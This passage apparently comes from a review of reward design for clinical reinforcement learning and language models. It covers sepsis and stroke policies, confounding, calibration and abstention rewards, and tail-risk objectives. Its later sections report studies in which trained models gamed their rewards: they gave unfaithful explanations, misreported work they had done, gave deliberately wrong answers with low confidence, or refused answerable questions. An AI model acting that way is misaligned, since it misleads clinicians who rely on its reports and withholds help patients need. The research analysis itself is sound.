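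The team estimated the value of the original policy at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors' at 0. If survival and death were still worth +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that at least 99.7% of patients survived. No known treatment for sepsis comes close to this, so the estimate is probably wrong. Comparing 99.5 with 90 therefore can't show that the penalties barely reduced the policy's value. The team also did not assess whether patients would do better without the decisions it had labelled dangerous.

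### Survival or recovery as the reward

A reward for survival alone measures an outcome everybody cares about, but it gives very little information about each decision. All 18 decisions in a 72-hour stay share one result, and that result can depend on how sick the patient was as well as on the treatment. Most later projects therefore add intermediate rewards for signs of recovery, and somebody has to decide how much each sign should count.

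One popular reward uses the SOFA score, which rates organ failure from 0 to 24, and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. In the version that Luo and colleagues describe, survival adds 15 to the reward and death subtracts 15. A one-point fall in SOFA adds 0.125, while a fall of 1 mmol/L in lactate adds about 1.5. A small change in one blood test therefore counts about as much as a 12-point fall in SOFA, which is half the scale.

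Another reward subtracts the patient's NEWS2 score, a measure of abnormal vital signs scaled between 0 and 1, at every step. It subtracts 1 more point if the patient dies. Suppose one patient has a score of 0.4 for 18 steps and survives, while another has a score of 0.8 for four steps and dies. The survivor's total is −7.2 and the other patient's is −4.2. A policy could therefore gain reward from an early death, because the subtractions stop when the patient dies.

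OVISS, a 2025 study by Kalimouttou and colleagues, has a milder form of the same problem. Its policy decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, a second vasopressor, in patients with septic shock who are already receiving noradrenaline. According to *OVISS*, an appraisal on The Bottom Line, a website that reviews intensive-care research, each hour of survival earned 1 point and death lost 20. Improvements in blood pressure, lactate, SOFA score and noradrenaline dose also earned points. Ignoring those other points, a patient who recovers enough to leave intensive care after 24 hours earns 24 points, the same as one who dies there after 44 hours. When the researchers gave all the components other than death equal weight, training no longer produced a policy that scored better than the doctors'.

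Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *medR*, had language models write the reward function instead. For each disease, a model selects the important measurements and writes code for a health score Φ, which is higher when they are closer to normal. Old measurements count for less. The reward for a step is

γ × Φ(next state) − Φ(current state) − λ × treatment intensity

where γ is slightly below 1, so that later rewards count for a little less. The charge for treatment should discourage the policy from improving the numbers with excessive doses. A patient's death does not enter the reward itself. But the model sees how strongly each measurement correlates with death when it makes its selection, and the team uses deaths again to help choose among the candidate functions.

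A weakness of this design is that a policy could score well by treating less. When the rewards for a whole stay are added up with the usual discounting, every intermediate Φ cancels, leaving only the first state, the last state and the penalties for treatment. The design also makes Φ shrink over time, to reward early recovery. This reduces the value of the last state, the only one of the two states that treatment can still affect, so the penalties matter more. The medR policies did recommend lower doses than those trained on hand-written rewards, which may be good or bad for patients.

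The team used weighted importance sampling to compare the rewards on three intensive-care tasks. The table shows scores for the version of medR that used GPT-4, and higher (less negative) scores are better.

| Reward used in training | Sepsis | Ventilation | Dialysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors' own decisions | −54.5 | −56.9 | −87.6 |
| Survival only | −45.3 | −31.1 | −35.0 |
| Intermediate only | −13.1 | −25.0 | −39.0 |
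| Survival and intermediate | −17.7 | −24.3 | −35.6 |
| medR | −12.4 | −19.0 | −34.7 |

Xu and colleagues report that medR's sepsis score is 77.3% higher than the doctors' (−12.4 against −54.5). That percentage is the gap between the two scores divided by 54.5, and it does not measure how many more patients would live. The scores were calculated with a reward function written by another language model, so they may favour policies trained on similar rewards. For dialysis, the uncertainty was so large (about −53 to −17 for medR) that the four trained policies can't be ranked. The sepsis policies also agreed with doctors on only 25–28% of decisions for patients who survived, which is close to the agreement rate that left ten records in the worked example.

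Doctors' summaries of a patient's stay could provide a reward that needs no hand-written weights. In *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment*, Tan, Chan and colleagues (2026) had a language model read the discharge summaries for about 25,000 intensive-care stays and rate each stay from 1 to 5, where 5 is a good recovery, 3 is survival with severe complications, and 1 is a rapid death that might have been preventable. On 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

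The team paired stays with different ratings and trained a reward model on the pairs with the Bradley–Terry formula. Pairs had more weight if their ratings were further apart and if the summaries contained more information about sepsis. The trained model gives a reward for every four-hour step. In the records, the total reward correlated more strongly with the number of days without organ support than a survival-only reward did (0.48 compared with 0.38), but slightly less strongly with survival itself (0.57 compared with 0.64).

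Unlike a survival reward, a summary can distinguish a smooth recovery from a survival that left the patient on dialysis. But doctors write the summary after they know the outcome, and they may be describing their own decisions. Tan's team also points out that off-policy evaluation can't fairly compare policies trained on different rewards, because someone has to choose one reward to score them all. They looked instead at whether patients did better when their doctors' doses were closer to the policy's, and found that they did, though there is another possible explanation.

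### When sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors treat sicker patients more intensively, and sicker patients do worse. A comparison of treated and untreated patients therefore mixes the effect of the treatment with the effect of the illness, a problem known as confounding.

Suppose a drug has no effect. There are 1,000 mildly ill patients, 90% of whom survive, and 1,000 severely ill patients, 50% of whom survive. Doctors give the drug to 20% of the mild group and 80% of the severe group. Of the 1,000 people who took it, 580 survive (180 mild and 400 severe). Of the 1,000 who didn't, 820 survive. The drug appears to cut survival by 24 percentage points, and a policy trained without information on severity would learn to withhold it.

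Comparing patients of equal severity removes the error only if the records contain what the doctors saw. Repeat prescriptions could have the same problem. If doctors refuse renewals more often to patients who look frail, refusals will seem to cause falls and hospital stays, and a policy without information on frailty may learn to approve renewals.

This could also explain part of Tan's result. The policy recommends little treatment for less ill patients, so those whose doses were furthest above the recommendation are the ones whose doctors treated them intensively, probably because they were sicker than their measurements suggested. The team adjusted for several measures of severity and found only weak links for a policy that chose doses at random. But a random policy doesn't recommend mostly low doses, so this comparison can't rule the explanation out. A policy that always gives the minimum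 dose would have been a better comparison. Tan's team describes its results as associations and doesn't claim that the policy causes better outcomes.

OVISS offers a rare chance to compare such a finding with a randomised trial. The researchers trained the policy on the records of 3,608 patients and tested it on those of 10,845 others. It tended to recommend starting vasopressin earlier than doctors did, at a noradrenaline dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. Patients whose doctors started the drug when the policy would have were less likely to die in hospital (adjusted odds ratio 0.81). If 30% of the other patients died, this ratio would mean that about 26% of these patients did.

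There were reasons for doubt from the start. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide to reading AI studies for clinicians, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs had found at most a small benefit (a relative risk of death of 0.95, with a range that included no effect). The Bottom Line adds that doctors also consider information the model lacked, such as heart ultrasound. It also suggests that the importance-sampling estimate may have relied mostly on clear-cut cases, where the policy and the doctors agreed, while an advisory system would matter most in difficult ones.

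The researchers calculated an E-value to check how vulnerable the result was to hidden differences between patients. The E-value is the weakest association that an unrecorded factor could have with both the treatment and the outcome and still explain the whole effect. In OVISS it was 1.46, so a factor that raised the odds of both by 46% would be enough. A doctor's overall impression of the patient could plausibly be that strongly associated with both.

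A randomised trial found that starting vasopressin earlier improved neither survival nor other outcomes (Deutsches Ärzteblatt, *Septischer Schock*, 2026). The trial covered 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals (Quotidiano Sanità, *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero*, 2026). In what appears to be its protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*, one group was to start vasopressin at a noradrenaline-equivalent dose of 0.1 and the other at 0.4.

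The OVISS policy and the doctors both started at doses between those thresholds, so the trial is a fair test of whether starting earlier helps in general. It doesn't test the OVISS policy itself, which also considers lactate, organ failure and the time since shock began. Choosing the right moment for each patient could still help, but earlier treatment alone is no longer a reason to expect the policy to work.

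### A gain that disappeared in stroke care

Confounding can also make a policy look better than it is. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) found this for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using data from 44,894 patients at 20 South Korean hospitals. The policy chose among six treatments, and the main reward was based on disability after three months, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

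That outcome depends heavily on how severe the stroke was to begin with. Rhee therefore trained a model to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and used the difference as a corrected reward:

corrected reward = (predicted disability − actual disability) ÷ 6

The reward is +0.17 for a patient with a predicted disability score of 4 and a final score of 3, and −0.17 for a patient with a predicted score of 1 and a final score of 2. A reward based only on low final disability would be higher for the second patient.

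| Reward | Estimated gain over doctors | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | 0.048 |
| With a penalty for early deterioration | +0.0101 | 0.0002 |
| Disability corrected for severity | +0.0033 | 0.132 |
| Disability and deterioration both corrected | +0.0025 | 0.291 |

A researcher who stopped at the second row could have reported a highly significant improvement over doctors. Its E-value of 18.37 would normally suggest that factors missing from the data could hardly explain the result, but an E-value doesn't test whether severity already contained in the reward has been mistaken for an effect of treatment. The same problem affected the estimate for disability after one year, where the correction reduced a gain of +0.0133 to −0.0004.

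In principle, the correction should not change the gain. The prediction uses only information from before treatment, so subtracting it shifts the value of every policy, including the doctors', by the same amount. If the gain shrinks, at least part of the original gain was probably an estimation error. The correction is therefore a useful test even for a developer who doesn't accept Rhee's account of the cause.

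The corrections are imprecise. Correcting disability but not the deterioration penalty gave an estimate of −0.0065, and correcting both brought it back up to +0.0025. Rhee also estimates that the method might remove up to 27% of a real benefit. But even the largest three-month gain, +0.0101, corresponds to only 0.06 of a point on the disability scale, and the smallest difference that matters to patients is about one point. These hospitals already followed the guidelines closely, so there may have been little left to improve, and the study doesn't rule out larger gains where treatment varies more.

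### When time steps reverse cause and effect

How developers divide the records into steps can also distort both training and evaluation. Suppose a nurse measures a high glucose level at 1 p.m. and raises the patient's insulin ten minutes later. With four-hour steps starting at noon, both events fall within one step. To keep an action's results out of the information used to choose it, developers often pair each action with measurements from the previous step. The training data then contains normal glucose in the morning, followed by extra insulin and then high glucose, as if the insulin had caused the rise.

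Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, looked for this error in real intensive-care records. When a glucose measurement and the insulin change that followed it fell in the same time step, dividing the data this way reversed their apparent order in more than 70% of cases. Averaging the measurements within a step also hid many episodes of dangerously high or low glucose.

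To find out whether this harms patients, the team used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that US regulators accept in place of animal tests. They trained one policy to act as a competent doctor for 30 virtual patients, making decisions at irregular intervals. They then trained three offline algorithms on the records of its decisions, either with the original timing or with the data divided into regular steps, and tested the resulting policies on the virtual patients.

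With the original timing, the two algorithms that learn from rewards did much better than the simulated doctor. With four-hour steps, all three algorithms did worse than the doctor, and up to 60% worse than the versions trained on the original timing. The developer would not have noticed, because fitted Q-evaluation on the same four-hour data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. Its predictions were reasonably accurate on the data with the original timing.

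The AI Clinician and Tan's policies both used four-hour steps. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies and found that 43 had converted their data to regular steps of some length. The effect may be larger or smaller in a real hospital, because the time between decisions was random in the simulation, while doctors act sooner when a patient gets worse. Doctors also have more information than the simulated policies did. A developer can avoid the problem by keeping the original times and using a training method that allows for unequal intervals.

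### Checks before believing an estimate

Rhee proposes six checks for a policy trained on medical records. The last column shows how the stroke study itself did.

| Check | What to look for | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|---|
| Compare direct evaluation with fitted Q-evaluation | Don't rely on the direct estimate if it is at least twice as high | 5 to 131 times as high |
| Effective sample size for importance sampling | At least 10% of the records | 0.21%, or about 94 patients |
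| E-value | A high value, though this is not sufficient | 18.37 for the largest three-month gain |
| Remove initial severity from the reward | The gain should remain | Fell to +0.0025 |
| Use a second method without reinforcement learning | The two should agree | Most of the apparent effect also disappeared |
| Compare subgroups | Patterns should be stable | A pattern by stroke severity remained, but one by hospital vanished |

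The second row rules out importance sampling for this dataset, so Rhee relied on fitted Q-evaluation. Rhee also applied the list of checks to three well-known studies, including the AI Clinician, none of which had reported fitted Q-evaluation or a similar method. The checks come from experience with one registry, and nobody has yet tested whether policies that pass them do better in practice.

The other studies suggest two additions, both inexpensive compared with a clinical trial. Luo's results support scoring random, minimum-dose and maximum-dose policies with the same estimator, and distrusting the estimator if it rates any of them above the doctors. Frost's results support evaluating the policy on data with the original timing, because fitted Q-evaluation, Rhee's preferred method, failed badly on four-hour steps.

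Failing these checks is a good reason not to try a policy on patients, but the checks can't replace a prospective trial, in which researchers follow what happens when doctors use the policy. Of the 50 studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, three included a prospective trial, two used a simulator, and the other 45 had only an estimate from past records.

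## Making the reward count uncertainty and severe errors

A recommended dose looks the same on screen whether the policy learned it from thousands of similar patients or from ten. Few of the rewards described so far train a model to show the doctor this difference. These rewards also average over all patients, so many small gains can outweigh one death. Developers have tried to fix the first problem by rewarding confidence estimates that match accuracy or by penalising wrong answers more than refusals, and the second by giving extra weight to the worst outcomes.

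### Why a right-or-wrong reward produces overconfidence

Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct diagnosis and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, so the model does best by always guessing. *TruthRL* (2025) reports that a reward of this kind quickly drove refusals to nearly zero.

The same reward also makes the model more certain of its guesses. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* that the average reward for a question is the total probability the model gives to correct answers. The model can therefore reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one correct answer. It will then tend to be just as certain of that answer on similar questions, because a small change in the question usually changes the model's probabilities only slightly. But a small change,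 such as one different blood result, can make that answer wrong.

Their proof slightly overstates the result, since a policy that divides its probability among several correct answers earns just as much reward. But the effect does appear in practice. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GRPO, its average confidence on a mathematics competition rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence also increased.

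A model's output can also include a stated confidence, such as "90% sure". If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, training does nothing to correct that number.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

reward = correctness − (stated confidence − correctness)²

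where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The squared error is the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasts.

Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the model states 100% confidence, it earns 1 when right and −1 when wrong, an average of 0.40. If it states 70%, it earns 0.91 when right and −0.49 when wrong, an average of 0.49. No other stated confidence gives a higher average. When the model states the true chance of being right, its average reward is the square of that chance, so it also earns more by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

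This second property depends on the weight of the squared error. Suppose a developer doubles this weight to improve calibration, and the model's best answer has a 40% chance of being right. If the model gives that answer and honestly states 40% confidence, its expected reward is 0.4 − 2 × 0.24 = −0.08. It would get a higher reward, 0, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* that models learn to do this. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with the doubled weight on questions from which they had removed some source passages. Its accuracy was 9.6% on the hardest questions and 53.0% on the easiest, compared with 21.0% and 62.7% for a model rewarded only for correctness. Accuracy fell to practically zero on one mathematics dataset but hardly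 changed on two other datasets. When they rewarded calibration alone, accuracy was near zero on all four. A medical model trained this way might lose accuracy on the difficult patients first and still have excellent calibration.

LA-CDM, a diagnostic model by Bani-Harouni and colleagues that orders tests for patients with abdominal pain, has a confidence reward with the same weakness. Before rescaling, the reward is log(confidence) when the model's leading diagnosis is right and log(1 − confidence) when it is wrong. A diagnosis with an honest confidence of 70% therefore earns −0.61 on average, while one that is certain to be wrong earns −0.01 if the stated confidence is 1%. LA-CDM probably avoided learning to give wrong diagnoses with low confidence because supervised fine-tuning taught it the diagnosis separately.

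Training raised the share of correct leading diagnoses from 75.7% to 81.9%. The calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy across bands of confidence, fell from 0.069 to 0.037. When the team removed the step in which the model names a leading diagnosis and its confidence, final accuracy fell from 82.3% to 78.5%. Because this removed both the diagnosis and the confidence, the drop doesn't show how much the confidence alone contributed.

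### Does accuracy suffer?

Researchers disagree about whether a calibration reward makes models less accurate. Damani's team reports almost no loss of accuracy, while Ma's team describes a conflict between accuracy and calibration. *RL-ARC* (Lee and Lee, 2026) also reports losses, and Puri and colleagues found a gain in diagnostic accuracy. The table compares models trained with RLCR and models rewarded only for correctness.

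| Study | Test | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Calibration error, correctness only | Calibration error, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Questions about text passages | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Puri and colleagues | Diagnosis from symptoms | 50% | 55% | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Ma and colleagues | Mathematics, Qwen model | 57.4% | 56.5% | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Lee and Lee | Mathematics, Qwen model | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
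| Lee and Lee | Mathematics, Llama model | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

Most of the losses in accuracy are small. Ma's team emphasises a larger one, from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so the difference is about two problems. They also found that the correctness-only model averaged 60.4% when it did not have to state a confidence and 57.4% when it did. Asking for a confidence may therefore reduce accuracy more than rewarding it does. On questions unlike the training data, RLCR was often more accurate than correctness-only training, scoring 56.2% compared with 53.9% in Damani's experiment.

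Ma attributes the conflict to confident answers usually being right more often than hesitant ones. If a model is overconfident on average, it can improve its calibration by giving the confident answers less often, which lowers its accuracy. But it could also keep the same answers and lower its stated confidence, which is what the best policy does by Damani's theorem. The two results are compatible because Ma's describes a pressure during training, while Damani's describes the policy that training should reach if it succeeds.

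To fix this, Ma applies the correctness reward only to the reasoning and answer, and the confidence reward only to the tokens of the stated number. The target for that number is a weighted average of the answer's correctness (1 or 0) and the share of correct answers in its group of rollouts. The resulting model had an average accuracy of 60.8% and a calibration error of 0.128, both better than RLCR's. However, the confidence reward uses absolute error instead of squared error, and Tan and colleagues note that absolute error does not guarantee honest confidence. With equal weights, a model that is right 70% of the time would get the highest reward by stating 85%.

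RL-ARC errs in the opposite direction because its extra penalties favour understating confidence. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. It loses reward for any gap between the two when the answer is right, and for any confidence in its reasoning when the answer is wrong. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, reaching 56.5% with the Qwen model and 56.7% with the Llama model, and lowered the calibration error to 0.18 and 0.25, respectively. But if both penalties had a weight of 1, a model that is right 70% of the time would earn the most reward by stating 58% confidence in its answer. That may help a model that starts out overconfident, but it could make a well-calibrated one too cautious.

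Models trained with a well-designed calibration reward seem to lose little accuracy, though the Llama result shows the loss can be larger. All these models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, and only Puri's result is medical.

Puri's team also trained its three-diagnosis model to state a confidence for each diagnosis. The combined confidence that the list contained a correct diagnosis had an error of 0.02, compared with 0.13 for a model trained without the calibration term. This worked less well on trivia questions with missing information, where the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time but the three confidences still added up to about 100%. A doctor reading a diagnosis list with this flaw would have little warning that the true condition might not be on it.

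### Forecasts of events that have not happened

Some recommendations depend on what will happen next, such as whether a patient will need hospital care within a month. A model can then state a probability without choosing an answer, and earn

reward = −(stated probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes training a 14-billion-parameter model this way on questions about world events. A missing or unreadable forecast earned −1 in one version and −0.25 in another. A forecast of 50% always earns −0.25, so under the milder penalty a model that would otherwise forecast 50% loses nothing by leaving the number out. According to the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model trained with a reward of this kind matched the reported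 accuracy of larger leading models and was better calibrated.

*Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that such training improves Brier scores by 5–10%, but warns that long training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. One likely reason is that each past question has a single recorded outcome, which a model can memorise after enough repetition instead of learning to judge the evidence. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the agent forecasts real events and receives its reward when the outcome is known. Its forecasts on a fixed set of 500 questions improved over eight days of training.

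In a hospital, a forecast can change the outcome. If a model warns that a patient is likely to be admitted and the doctor prevents the admission by changing the treatment, the reward counts the warning as an error. Rewarding forecasts is therefore safest while nobody acts on them, or when the records show what the doctors did in response.

### Setting a price on wrong answers

A simpler approach is to let the model decline to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and declining earns 0. If p is the chance of being right, answering earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75%. In general, a penalty of λ makes answering worthwhile above

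λ ÷ (1 + λ)

*TIAR* (2026) notes that the common rewards of +1, −1 and 0 set this threshold at 50%. A penalty of 50 raises it to 98%, which matches the 2% danger threshold for referring a prescription request.

Scoring a declined case as zero assumes that passing it to someone else has no downside. If declining scores −0.2 instead, the threshold with a penalty of 3 falls from 75% to 70%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which includes medical exam questions, keeps the penalty at 1 and varies the reward for saying "I don't know". A reward of 0.5 would give a threshold of 75%. Both approaches require someone to decide how a delayed answer compares with a wrong one, which depends on how long the patient will wait for a doctor.

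Even with the right penalty, training may not teach the model when to refuse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows how a model can end up refusing everything. Suppose the model is right on 60% of questions. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, answering every question earns −0.6 on average and refusing every question earns 0. The best policy is to answer only the questions with a chance above 75% of being answered correctly, but early in training the model may not be able to pick them out, so it becomes more likely to refuse all of them. Once it refuses almost always, few rollouts contain an answer to learn from, and the KL penalty's pull back towards answering weakens at the same rate. The average reward rises from −0.6 towards 0, which looks like progress. In the paper's experiments, within ten training steps, models stopped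 answering questions they could still solve.

GRPO adds a second problem because it divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If a group of eight rollouts contains one answer and seven refusals, the answer gets an advantage of +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 or 50. When answers are rare, the model therefore learns a confidence threshold of 50% for answering, whatever threshold the developer intended.

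*KARL* (2026) describes a similar trap early in training, when many groups contain only wrong answers and refusals, so they always reinforce refusing. One countermeasure is to penalise unnecessary refusals. In *Abstain-R1* (2026), accuracy on answerable questions dropped sharply without such a penalty, and a penalty of 1 worked better than one of 0.5. But the penalty requires labels showing which questions the model should have answered, and doctors may disagree about whether a patient's record contains enough information for a decision.

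Che's team recommends training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, and rewarding it for both correctness and calibration. Software then withholds answers whose confidence is below a chosen threshold. In their experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the share of questions answered. A clinic could also require 98% confidence for a blood thinner and 80% for a skin cream without retraining the model.

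Stated confidence can help a clinic choose which answers to check only if it tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 62% of the time and always states 62% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong. In Damani's main test, a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time with RLCR, compared with 50%, the same as chance, for the model rewarded only for correctness.

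The confidence must also be accurate near the threshold, but the RLCR reward does little to ensure this when the threshold is high. If a model's stated confidence is 99% but its true chance of being right is 95%, its error rate is five times what that confidence implies, yet its average reward falls by only 0.0016.

A theorem proved by Tan and colleagues explains why. It implies that the RLCR reward is equivalent to combining the abstention rewards for every threshold from 0% to 100%, with more weight on the low ones. Thresholds above 95% get 0.25% of the total weight. They also tested a reward that weights all thresholds equally, under which the penalty for the same overstatement is 0.04, about 25 times the RLCR penalty. With this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model was about as accurate on three of the four datasets as with a correctness reward. On the fourth, a mathematics set, its accuracy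 on the easiest questions was 33%, compared with 53% with the correctness reward. A developer who needs reliable confidence near 98% could try a reward of this kind, but would have to check that the model still learns the task.

### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose one policy earns 1 point for 99% of patients and −20 for the other 1%, who suffer a severe harm, so its mean reward is 0.79. A second, more cautious policy always earns 0.75. Ordinary reward training would select the first because its mean is higher.

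Another way to compare them is by the average of their worst results, called conditional value at risk or CVaR. For the first policy, the worst 5% consists of 1% at −20 and 4% at 1, so the average is −3.2. For the cautious policy it is 0.75. To train on this quantity, developers can use the equivalent formula

CVaR = maximum over η of [η − average of max(η − reward, 0) ÷ α]

where α is the share of worst results to count and η is a cutoff that the software learns along with the policy. With α = 0.05 and η = 1, the first policy gets 1 − (0.01 × 21) ÷ 0.05 = −3.2, as before.

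Using the tail average still requires deciding how bad the harm is. Across 100 patients, the cautious policy gives up 24 points of ordinary benefit to prevent one severe harm. If −20 is the right value for that harm, the first policy is better, and it has the higher mean. If the harm should count as −25, the cautious policy already has the higher mean and no tail objective is needed. CVaR is most useful when the developer doesn't trust the value assigned to the harm, but then somebody has to choose α.

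### Limiting the average harm

A developer can also set a limit on harm and maximise the reward within it. The usual method uses a Lagrange multiplier, a charge μ that training adjusts as it goes:

reward − μ × (harm − limit)

The software raises μ while measured harm is above the limit and lowers it when harm is below.

Suppose the limit in the example is 4 severe harms per 1,000 patients. The first policy causes 10 per 1,000 and the cautious one causes none, so the best permitted mixture uses the first policy for 40% of patients. The multiplier settles at 4 points per severe harm, which raises the total penalty for each one from 20 points to 24. The developer no longer has to find that penalty, but must justify the limit of 4 per 1,000.

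Safe RLHF, a 2024 method, limited the average harm of language models' answers. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) object in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* that very safe answers can offset dangerous ones in the average. For example, if a safe answer has a harm score of −1 and a dangerous one has a score of 50, a model that gives one dangerous answer in 100 averages −0.49, which easily satisfies a limit of zero. Counting severe harms, as in the example above, avoids this problem but requires a definition of "severe".

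### A model with an adjustable level of caution

Earlier tail-risk methods for language models fixed α during training, so a hospital that wanted a different level of caution had to train another model. Liu's team trained one model that takes α as an input. Their method adds a small set of parameters and mixes them differently for each value of α. They trained the model on values from 10% to 90% and tested it on values in between that were not used in training.

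The main experiments used a model with only 70 million parameters. One task was to respond to potentially harmful requests, and a separate model scored the safety of the answers. The table gives the average scores of the worst 20% and the worst 80% of answers. Higher scores mean safer answers.

| Model | Worst 20% | Worst 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | −2.83 | −2.38 |
| Untrained, with the risk level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 |
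| Trained for the worst 90% only | 5.57 | 8.74 |
| Trained for the worst 10% only | 8.48 | 9.14 |
| Separate model trained for each level | 8.58 | 9.21 |
| One adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 |

The adjustable model did almost as well as separate models trained for each level. However, the model trained only for the worst 10% was nearly as good at both levels, so there was little reason to adjust the level on this task. Extra caution seemed to have almost no downside because the score measured only safety, not whether the answers helped anyone. A model could probably have scored well by refusing to answer.

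Caution seemed to lower scores more when the task was to write positive film reviews. At the 80% level, the model trained for the worst 10% scored 0.79, while a model trained for the 80% level scored 0.91, though scores varied a good deal between runs. To show how caution can hurt patients, a medical evaluation would need to score missed treatment and needless referral as well as harm.

The objective can also miss consistently bad answers to rare patients. Liu and colleagues compute the worst results separately for each prompt, over the answers the model might give, and then average over prompts. This discourages a model from occasionally giving a dangerous answer to an ordinary patient. But if the model always gives the same bad answer to an unusual kind of patient, the worst 5% of answers for that patient are no worse than the rest. If such patients make up 1% of the total, the objective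 in the earlier example would be 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−20) = 0.79, which is the ordinary mean. The high-risk losses in simulated patients were partly of this kind, because they fell on particular cases. To protect such patients, a developer would have to take the worst results across patients as well as across answers.

Liu's team found no generally accepted way to choose α in any field that uses CVaR. For medical and other high-stakes uses, they recommend restricting users to a tested range and recording their choices, because the same control can make a model more or less cautious.

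### How many severe errors it takes

Each of these methods for handling severe harm requires an estimate of how often the harm occurs. If it occurs in 1% of answers, most groups of eight rollouts will contain no instance of it, and even a sample of 100 answers has a 37% chance of containing none. In a sample without the harm, the first policy in the example would appear to earn 1 point every time, and both the mean and the tail average would rank it above the cautious one.

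With 1,000 graded answers, the expected number of severe errors is 10, but anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. The estimated average of the worst 5% could therefore lie between about −0.7 and −5.7. The estimated mean could lie between 0.66 and 0.92, too wide a range to tell whether the first policy beats the cautious policy's 0.75. Liu's analysis of the training error also implies that sampling more answers to the same prompts is not enough, because part of the error shrinks only as the number of prompts grows.

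Showing that a harm is rare takes even more cases. If a model makes no severe errors in n independent cases, the 95% upper limit on its severe error rate is about 3 ÷ n. In British general practice, one prescribed item in 550 was found to contain a severe error. To show that a prescribing model has a lower rate, a developer would need about 1,650 cases without a severe error, each checked by someone able to recognise one. A single severe error would raise the requirement to about 2,600 cases.

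Oversampling high-risk patients reduces the number of cases needed if the developer knows which patients are at risk and reweights the results to match the clinic's patients. Oversampling, a high penalty and a small α don't help with a danger that the reward leaves out.

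## What reward training does to explanations and to behaviour outside the task

A doctor with two minutes to approve a renewal can't repeat the model's work, so the decision often rests on the reasons the model gives. A careful doctor may notice a medically wrong reason, but will find it much harder to spot a sound one that had nothing to do with the answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it names what led the model to its answer.

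Suppose the model refuses to renew the 74-year-old's ramipril and writes that the last kidney test is 14 months old. Someone could check whether the date mattered by changing it to last week and running the model again. If the model still refuses, but now writes that the patient may be frail, the date probably didn't decide the first refusal, although most doctors would have accepted it as the reason. A doctor reviewing one request can't make this comparison because they see only one version of the record.

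### Why a reward for the answer doesn't make the reasons faithful

Reward training makes a feature more common only if rollouts with the feature earn more than rollouts without it. When β is large and the policy moves only a little, the formula for the optimum under a KL penalty implies

change in share ≈ share × (1 − share) × (average reward with the feature − average reward without it) ÷ β

Suppose half of all rollouts contain a faithful explanation and the reward depends only on the decision. If the decision is right 80% of the time with or without a faithful explanation, both groups have the same average reward and the faithful share stays at 50%. But the unfaithful rollouts might come from a habit that their explanations omit, such as approving whatever the last doctor approved. If that habit gives the right decision 90% of the time and working through the record does so 80% of the time,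 the faithful share falls to 47.5% at β = 1. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal framework for measuring such pressures in real training runs.

Wen and colleagues found that rewarding correct answers in mathematics can also improve the reasoning, but medical decisions often leave more room for shortcuts. In Lee and colleagues' gene–disease experiment, the outcome reward made the verdicts far more accurate but the evidence behind them slightly worse.

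Written reasoning can influence a model's answer only if it comes before the answer, because each new token depends only on earlier ones. The exam model in *Med-RLVR* learned to state its answer first and justify it later.

Reading a model's reasoning for signs of dishonesty may not help much. *Why do models task game*, a study mainly of DeepSeek v4 Pro, looked at cases where models misreported the work they had done. The reasoning often contained no plan to mislead. A typical line before a false report was "Let me summarize what I've done." It is unclear whether such a model intends to deceive or has just picked up a habit of writing reports that sound complete.

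### What happens when the reward covers the reasons

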